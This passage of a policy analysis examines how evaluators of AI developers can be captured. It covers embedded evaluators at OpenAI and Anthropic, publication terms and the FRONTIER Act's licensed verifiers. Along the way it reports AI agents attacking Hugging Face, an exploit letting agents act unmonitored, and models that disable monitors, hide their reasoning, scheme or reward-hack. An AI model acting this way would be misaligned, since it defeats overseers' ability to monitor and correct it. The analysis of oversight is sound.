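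A job like this proves that a company valued the person's knowledge or contacts, but not that the person favoured the company while in office. It also gives current officials reason to think they could be hired too. A few months before Kelly joined Anthropic, her institute published the test in which the company's safeguards mostly failed, so that finding evidently did not prevent her hiring. This is weak evidence either way, because it is a single case, the test was joint, and its criticism was mild.

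Favouritism like that of the patent examiners would be hard to detect at the AI institutes, because they have tested few models and kept many of the results confidential. A researcher with access to their records could still look for milder wording in reports on the developers that later hired the testers. The records would need to include early drafts, since a tester who wanted a job might cut a criticism from a draft before anyone else saw it.

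### Researchers who joined the institutes

The institutes have also recruited from the developers. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had led research on alignment at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Former employees know which tests an unsafe model can pass, and are less likely to accept a technical explanation that doesn't make sense. They may also have friends at the company, and might assume that its usual practices are reasonable because they used to follow them.

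Makkai and Braithwaite's study of nursing home inspectors suggests this risk is manageable, since inspectors' past jobs in the industry had little bearing on how strictly they enforced the rules. Even so, an institute could sensibly keep new staff from testing a former employer's models for their first year or two.

Burns gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to lead CAISI. Selling or surrendering shares removes the most obvious financial conflict, but not friendships or loyalty. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. This could be a legitimate worry about capture, but the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, and before appointing Burns it had known, or could easily have found out, where he had worked.

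His removal may make recruitment harder. A researcher at an AI developer who is considering a government post now has to expect to lose valuable shares and might still be dismissed within days for having owned them. CAISI hires only American citizens and competes with some of the best-paying employers in the country. If the risk of dismissal also deters people who have worked at developers, CAISI will depend more on the developers to explain their own models.

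## Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

The private evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 could learn more about how the companies work than government testers could. No law determined what the evaluators could see, whom they could talk to or what they could publish, so they had to negotiate these terms with the companies.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to spend two days there. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

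METR told AFP that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*), so it presumably had no fee at stake. But it depended on OpenAI for information. The researchers noticed some gaps in that information but might have missed less obvious ones. They also had far more material than three people could read in six days. Mother Jones reported that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

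OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. However, they also said they had worried that the report might deter developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

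Evaluators seldom admit this. The admission suggests that the need for future access can influence a report even when the evaluator takes no money and the company makes no threat. This influence is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because there is no sign that OpenAI intended it. Wei and colleagues' looser test is hard to apply without seeing the earlier drafts. The researchers may have been right, since the public would learn less if developers stopped inviting evaluators.

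METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for a separate test of the company's system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes strict terms. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose that it had done so. The summary still reported several new vulnerabilities, and the two groups said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

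### The September promises

In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI and promised to embed outside evaluators at his company. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match this commitment and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

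On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the field, signed a public letter on what would make such evaluators "meaningfully independent". By October it had more than 200 signatures. AFP and Reuters report these minimum conditions:

- no ownership or governance of the evaluator by the leading AI companies;
- no other significant commercial business with them;
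- no payment or reward that depends on what the evaluator finds;
- independent control of findings;
- broad access to the companies;
- protection from retaliation.

The first three conditions guard against material capture, and broad access reduces information dependence. None of the six addresses cultural capture, which Kwak considered the hardest influence to reverse. The conditions may omit it because nobody can write a simple rule to stop evaluators from admiring a company's engineers.

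On 29 September President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, judged it a small but real step forward. The accord did not specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews, and a developer could apparently comply by choosing its own evaluator and writing most of the terms.

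### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the open letter appeared. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture acquired, leads the work, which includes red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), testing safeguards, and assessing whether models act as their developers intend. Faculty has presented itself as a leader in building AI that is "safe and ethical by design", according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition*.

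Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". It also said they could verify that it was keeping its safety commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But the company had not yet decided what evaluators could see or how they would report their findings.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The deal is not exclusive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can evaluate other developers.

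Anthropic had already announced a partnership with Accenture in December 2025 to bring its Claude models to Accenture's corporate customers. The partnership included a joint product to help those customers' technology chiefs adopt Anthropic's coding tool, and Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants for the work. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture therefore appears to fail the letter's condition on commercial business with respect to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

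Nothing suggests that Accenture's fee depends on its findings. But a report that Claude was unsafe could reduce Accenture's sales even if Anthropic did not object. If Accenture earned, say, $100 million a year from helping customers use Claude, and a harsh report put off a tenth of them, it would lose about $10 million a year. In the earlier formula, B was the value of what the inspected firm offers an inspector for silence. Here B is the revenue Accenture would keep from its own customers, so Anthropic does not have to offer anything.

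Unlike a small evaluator, Accenture has many other clients, so Anthropic could not threaten its survival by ending the contract. Accenture could also protect Faculty's staff by keeping their pay and promotion separate from sales of Claude. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI will help its evaluations. This is plausible for some risks, but less so for the risk that a model deceives its own developer.

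METR discussed working at Anthropic with its own funding, which would remove the fee but not every tie. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who worried about overzealous testing, has questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such connections can lead to cultural capture, but METR has the right to publish without Anthropic's approval, so readers at least have a way to judge its independence.

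### Who controls what evaluators publish

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over evaluators' publications. The companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, less than a month after Amodei had promised the opposite. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

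Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

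Anthropic has a point that new firms may misread a result that an experienced evaluator would understand. A right to comment would deal with that. A right to approve also makes evaluators earn the freedom to publish by getting on well with the company. Until the company decides they have earned it, they have a reason to be agreeable.

Redacting a trade secret can also obscure an evaluator's findings. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method teaches a model to hide its reasoning. The method may be a genuine trade secret, but the finding makes little sense without it. After a redaction made in good faith, readers would learn only that something in training had caused a problem. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps between trade secrets and findings lead to arguments. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator needed the company's consent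 to publish confidential information.

OpenAI's terms changed considerably during 2026. In June, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on one of OpenAI's models, as METR (2026) disclosed in the report.

| OpenAI assessment | Control over publication |
| --- | --- |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text |
| METR and Redwood's test of monitoring, July–August | Broad summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
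| Apollo Research's pilot, from November | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain their effect |

Apollo's terms are better for readers. But an evaluator inside a company sees more of what the company considers confidential, so the company could remove a lot even with a narrower right to redact.

### The four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four private evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on scope, secure workplaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

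| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
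| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It matters to evaluators because a model can learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted.

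In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or the systems that control them, or those of their successors. The team will investigate whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. OpenAI agreed to provide training data, unreleased models, records of flagged behaviour and researchers who can explain them.

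METR may sample versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour and records of what the monitors caught, and it can decide what to search for. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. The agreement therefore lets METR examine one large training run closely, but other parts of the company may have different problems.

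Transluce comes closest to a back-check, because it reviews tests that OpenAI has already run. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's investigation of how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns a reward by cheating). The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. Until then, Transluce can judge the quality of OpenAI's tests but may not learn whether OpenAI's managers pay attention to them.

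Goodfire is more like a supplier to OpenAI than an inspector. Its researchers study the computations inside a model, and OpenAI's staff will use the results to improve safety. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's research may well make the models safer, but outsiders should not count it as much of a check on OpenAI.

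OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. Apollo's work likewise starts from four claims, one of which is that training did not encourage subversion. Definite claims are useful because an evaluator can prove them wrong, but they also direct attention to what the company has chosen to claim, which is a form of agenda-setting. Apollo was already studying subversion, so OpenAI probably did not impose that subject on it. But as thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

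### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised. It must keep a record of formal conversations and do its work on OpenAI's computers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI can also withhold information if it considers sharing impractical for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

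The agreement then limits what Apollo may publish from conversations with employees:

1. An employee tells Apollo something relevant.
2. Apollo may publish it if it can establish the fact independently, or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true.
3. If OpenAI declines to attest it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can publish it. If Apollo cannot get the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, readers learn that OpenAI would not confirm something about monitoring, but not what the engineer said.

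The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story. The right to disclose a refusal also discourages OpenAI from refusing often. But asking for an attestation may reveal to managers what somebody told Apollo, and with a short list of authorised employees, they might guess who it was. An employee who expects this may say nothing.

This worry became more serious when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before the announcement. All three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety.

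The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during the week of the departure. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and "nobody had a good answer". Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly, Boise State Public Radio reported.

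It is unclear from the public statements whether the researchers broke a rule. A company can reasonably dismiss people who share confidential information outside agreed channels. The three have an obvious reason to criticise the employer that dismissed them, but the published terms support several of their complaints about access.

Even a justified dismissal could discourage other employees from talking. An engineer worried about a model knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information they shared with outsiders, but may not know exactly what it was. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell evaluators. Protecting only the evaluators from retaliation would not help, because they rely on employees to tell them where to look.

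### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics said the four agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could see Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team. Transluce itself said the access it had for its assessment was not comparable to an employee's.

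OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the evaluators had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company added that the evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The critics are right that someone who stays for six weeks, cannot read the company's messages and needs approval to talk to most colleagues does not have an employee's access in the ordinary sense of the words. But OpenAI is right that the access is valuable, because METR can study records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which many employees presumably never see.

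"Employee-like" is too vague to settle such arguments. In October METR suggested a better standard for independent experiments, which was access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Under that standard, an evaluator would normally get the code and conversations that an OpenAI safety researcher uses to investigate the same problem, but would not be entitled to the company's payroll records.

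OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The programme may well satisfy the accord, whose terms are so general that almost any independent review would meet them.

### Which terms could lead to capture

Each term can make an evaluator more or less likely to adopt the company's view, and some do both. The table includes measures that Reuters reported were under discussion.

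| Term | Mechanism | Probable effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic pays a business partner to evaluate it | Material capture | Increases it |
| METR uses its own money at Anthropic | Material capture | Reduces it, though METR still needs access |
| Second assessments for METR and Transluce that are not yet certain | Material capture | Increases it |
| Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods at OpenAI | Material capture | Reduces it |
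| OpenAI approves members of the evaluator's team | Cultural capture | Increases it if the company favours agreeable people |
| Stays of six weeks to four months | Cultural capture | Probably reduces it |
| Company staff watch evaluators work | Cultural capture and information dependence | Increases both |
| Approved contacts and no Slack | Information dependence | Increases it |
| Attestation of what employees say | Information dependence | Increases it, but evaluators can disclose refusals |
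| Apollo may explain what it could not assess | Information dependence | Does not reduce it, but warns readers |

The possibility of a second assessment could tempt an evaluator to soften its first report. This is easy to overlook because a second assessment sounds like progress. OpenAI has said it intends to give Transluce better access next year, but has not committed to it. A harsh first report could put that access at risk, or Transluce might fear that it would. OpenAI could remove the temptation by committing to the second assessment before the first one ends.

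Escorts are a reasonable precaution around valuable secrets. But an evaluator who spends weeks with the same escort may come to like and trust them, and employees may say less in front of a colleague. A security guard with no part in the research would cause fewer of these problems.

Short stays give evaluators less time to form friendships, but they can still defer to the company, as at the New York Fed. Some evaluators also already know the company. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on several studies before the pilot, including tests of training meant to prevent models from scheming.

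### Restricted evaluators and captured ones

Evaluators might write a reassuring report about a dangerous model because restricted access kept them from seeing some of the evidence, or because they had been captured and judged the evidence they saw too leniently.

Suppose a developer has trained ten models, and three of them tried to disable their monitors. An honest evaluator who can examine only one model, chosen at random, has a 70% chance of finding nothing. A captured evaluator might examine all ten, find the three attempts and accept the developer's explanation that they were harmless glitches.

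Narrow access and capture need different remedies. An evaluator with narrow access needs to see more models. A back-check would not help much, because a second team with the same access could also find nothing. A back-check would be more useful with a captured evaluator, because a second team that examined the same records independently might well reject the developer's explanation.

Restrictions on access can still lead to capture, because an evaluator who has to argue for every document may stop asking for the ones it doubts it will get. To outsiders, the evaluator would seem satisfied with its access. A log of what each evaluator asked for and when the company answered would make this problem easier to spot.

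### Trade secrets, security and imperfect pilots

Anthropic and OpenAI have serious reasons to limit evaluators' access. Both may soon sell shares to the public at valuations that investors hope will reach a trillion dollars, and much of that value depends on methods that rivals would like to copy. Even an evaluator who steals nothing cannot forget how one developer solved a problem when assessing another. Accenture plans to evaluate several developers, and it also helps sell AI systems.

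Some redactions protect the public too. METR and Redwood found an exploit that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Publishing the details before OpenAI fixed it could have helped an attacker. This is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, but not to hide that a weakness exists.

Companies may also want redactions for less admirable reasons. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in the week of the November agreements, alleging that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, showed a loss of control. A critical report could become evidence in such a case. A company could request the same redaction to protect trade secrets, maintain security or avoid legal embarrassment, and outsiders may be unable to tell which reason it had. Someone trusted by both sides could check by reading the full text, but only if the evaluators' contracts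 allowed it.

Evaluators have reasons to accept terms they dislike. OpenAI did not have to admit anyone, so the realistic alternative to a narrow assessment in late 2026 was probably no assessment. A bill that would require licensed verifiers might change that, but it was not yet law. Evaluators who enter can also push for better terms. The Hugging Face investigators got four extra days and better transcripts because they were there to notice what was missing.

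Apollo Research seems to have cared most about being honest with readers. It describes its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the pilot. thezvi was glad that credible groups were doing valuable work, but insisted that OpenAI had not kept its promise. Nathan Calvin, who criticized the narrow terms, called the projects reasonable collaborations if they lead to better ones.

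That condition is hard to enforce. OpenAI says it wants the pilots to inform standards for the whole industry, so terms that evaluators accept as temporary could become normal. The company also gets some public credit for independent review before anyone has published a finding. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators could protect themselves by agreeing in advance on the minimum access they would accept in a second round and jointly refusing anything less. A developer would find it harder to impose its terms on one evaluator if it could not simply hire another.

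### Apollo's complaint in December

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo's evaluators the access it had promised. Meinke wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's entire scope as part of one model's training. According to Infobae, outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend.

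Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused.

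The two accounts may be partly compatible, because Apollo agreed to work in two stages and Chen was describing initial access. One training run could be enough to begin studying whether training encourages subversion, but not to find out whether models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, which Apollo also planned to examine. If OpenAI intends to widen access in the second stage, the disagreement is mostly about timing, and the company could settle it by publishing the schedule.

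Nightingale had already called Apollo's access "insufficient" in a memo and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would disappoint people who want to know whether the models are safe, but it would be more useful than a confident report based on too little evidence.

Meinke's complaint also counts against the idea that OpenAI had captured Apollo. An evaluator that had adopted the company's views, or mainly wanted another contract, would probably have kept the disagreement private. The complaint is weaker evidence of how Apollo will judge what it finds, because complaining about missing evidence is easier than telling a company that its model is dangerous. By early December nobody had announced a date for Apollo's final report.

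## Proposed safeguards for AI developers' inspectors

Apollo Research could complain publicly about its access at OpenAI, but no law entitled it to more. Two kinds of proposal would give inspectors legal backing. One would have government officials supervise AI developers continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises large banks. The other would have the government license private verifiers and require the largest developers to hire one. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026.

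### Government supervisors

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results. If something looked worrying, they could ask for more data, read internal documents, interview employees or sit in on meetings. At first they might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

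Wills prefers this to detailed rules because AI changes quickly and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could also find out about models that a developer uses only internally, which a test before public release would miss. Few supervisors would be needed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms were building such systems. Teams of 15 at ten firms would require 150 people, about the number of resident inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

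Discretion makes supervision flexible, but it also makes capture easier. A supervisor who trusts a developer can be lenient without breaking any rule, by not asking an awkward question. Wills accepts that supervisors can become too deferential, especially when companies pay far more than the government. In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), he defends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. Deferential supervisors might not achieve it, so his case depends partly on how well safeguards against capture work.

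### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Other writers want private bodies to do the checking. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers pay for oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

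The most detailed federal version is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four colleagues in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts the developers of the most capable models by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
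| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, and a licensed verifier that continuously assesses whether its safeguards are adequate |

The verifier's job is valuable because an audit alone would hold a developer only to promises that it wrote itself.

The developer chooses both the auditor and the verifier. For the yearly audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The part of the bill on licensed verifiers has no such rule about pay and does not specify who pays them, though the developer presumably would.

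A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write most of the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders for independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary could license only applicants that had demonstrated this independence and had an adequate plan for assessing developers. Accenture might not qualify, because it helps its customers adopt Anthropic's models.

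The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if, among other things:

- it had submitted a misleading plan, or had seriously departed from its plan;
- a change had compromised its independence;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to carry out adequate advice.

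The exception for verifiers that gave warning sensibly rewards strictness. But it might also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every fault they can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

A finding would go through several steps:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it is doing about the recommendations.
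3. The verifier has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Because both receive the report at once, the developer could not formally approve it first, as OpenAI did with METR's report in June 2026. The developer could still argue over a draft, and the bill does not expressly require the verifier to record that. If federal or state officials thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary could read the full text and decide.

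A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. No embedded evaluator had this kind of support in 2026. For less urgent problems, the bill would require a developer to describe its planned fixes but leave the deadline for making them to later regulations.

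The verifier would judge safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. This question is so broad that a verifier who admired the developer's work might sincerely overestimate the benefits, and a second team could not easily prove the estimate wrong.

GAO would report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity, and anything that threatened their independence. The first report would be due within a year of the law's passage. But developers would have at least a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier, so GAO might have few assessments to examine by then.

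### Where the bill stands

The bill was still with House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 cosponsors as of mid-November. OpenAI supports the bill, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

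Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Continuous independent evaluation is among the leading proposals, but Congress had not agreed on what final legislation should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). President Trump has also resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

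### State laws

Connecticut has gone further than any other state with licensed verifiers, according to AI Frontiers. A law it enacted in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A company certified by a verifier would have a stronger position in court but could still be liable. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

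Accounts conflict over whether California's SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers reports that it failed in the 2026 session. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for harm if they met the standards of an accredited private body. A certificate that valuable would give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. Connecticut's more limited benefit gives them less reason to do so, which fits Laffont and Tirole's advice to reduce what a firm can gain by capturing its overseer.

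The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for audits, verification, transparency or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the state laws the act targets. State attorneys general could still request verifiers' reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

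A single national system would spare developers from duplicate audits. But if the federal licensing office became too lenient, no state could make up for it by requiring a stricter audit.

### Can a verifier be strict with its own client?

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported dirty plants as clean. AI verifiers would also have very few possible clients, so a verifier with two developers as clients could lose half its income by offending one.

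In an invented example, a verifier's contract with a developer is worth $20 million a year and should last five years. A harsh report raises by 20 percentage points the chance that the developer will hire someone else, so it costs the verifier 0.20 × $20 million × 5 = $20 million on average.

If a softened report has a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty must reach $400 million to deter it. That is four times the value of the whole contract, so losing a licence would probably not be enough. With a 25% chance, the necessary penalty falls to $80 million, and losing a licence might well be enough.

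The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which could raise the chance of discovering mistakes. However, the Act does not require a different verifier to do them, and a verifier checking its own work has little reason to find a mistake.

The bill would leave the loss of a licence as the main deterrent for licensed verifiers. It makes them immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, with a narrow exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. It also forbids them to mislead knowingly, but sets no fine for doing so. Some immunity may be necessary, because few private bodies would accept work in which one honest mistake could bankrupt them.

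### The insurance alternative

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then be risking their own money when they judged a developer's safety.

Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion in damage. A careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing that much damage, and a careless one has a 3% chance. Expected claims are $10 million a year for the careful developer and $30 million for the careless one. The insurer has a good reason to send strict inspectors, because if it charges the careless developer the careful developer's premium, it loses $20 million a year on average.

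Insurers might still underestimate the risk. They would have few past accidents to learn from, and an insurer that wanted more business might charge too little after several years without an accident. Their inspectors would also depend on developers for information.

A very large accident would exceed the cover. If the damage came to $100 billion, the insurer in the example would pay 1% of it, and would have no more financial reason to prevent that disaster than one costing $1 billion. Insurance therefore seems more promising for accidents an insurer could afford to cover than for the worst catastrophes. It could supplement other inspections, and a disagreement between the insurer's inspector and the licensed verifier would be a useful warning.

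### Public testers or private experts

Some legislators want the government to do more of the checking itself. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would create a process for testing and verifying AI models, led by the standards agency NIST. Developers would not choose the tester or control its income. But NIST already houses CAISI, the testing centre whose reports the administration stopped, so a new law would also need to protect the testers from political interference.

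Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for the secure use of AI agents. Clear standards would give public or private inspectors something like the agreed limits that nuclear inspectors can cite.

Defenders of private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less than the companies building it do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition is supposed to keep their standards high. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. A member of Fathom argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

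The argument about expertise is convincing, because CAISSI seems unlikely to be able to do all this work soon given its budget and recruitment problems. The argument about competition is weaker, because verifiers would compete for developers' business and so would be encouraged to be strict only if developers wanted strict verifiers. Some developers might, to reassure customers or insurers, but one in a hurry to release a model might prefer a more lenient verifier.

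Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who supports outside assessment, says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, Broadband Breakfast reported. A paper she co-wrote also warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. Stigler had the same worry about regulation, but the bill's high thresholds reduce the risk of such moats, because most newcomers would not need a licensed verifier.

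Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill would require developers and verifiers to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years, but this would not help much if nobody at the developer had written down why it approved a risky release.

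### Rotation and job bans

Wills lists eight safeguards that other regulators have used or could use to keep supervisors independent. Most would suit private verifiers too.

He recommends moving supervisors to another institution at least every five years, mainly to guard against cultural capture. But five years is a long time in AI, and the New York Fed's teams were deferential even though their heads moved on sooner. Postings of one or two years would make more sense, although the agency would still lose some knowledge of the developer's staff and internal systems with each move.

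To protect trade secrets, an agency might have to keep each inspector away from other developers for a while between postings, which would require extra staff:

staff needed = posts × (length of posting + length of gap) ÷ length of posting

An agency that places 15 inspectors at each of six developers has 90 posts to fill. It would need 180 inspectors if one-year postings were followed by one-year gaps, or 135 if the postings lasted two years. Inspectors between postings could train new staff or write standards, but there may not be 180 qualified people willing to do the job.

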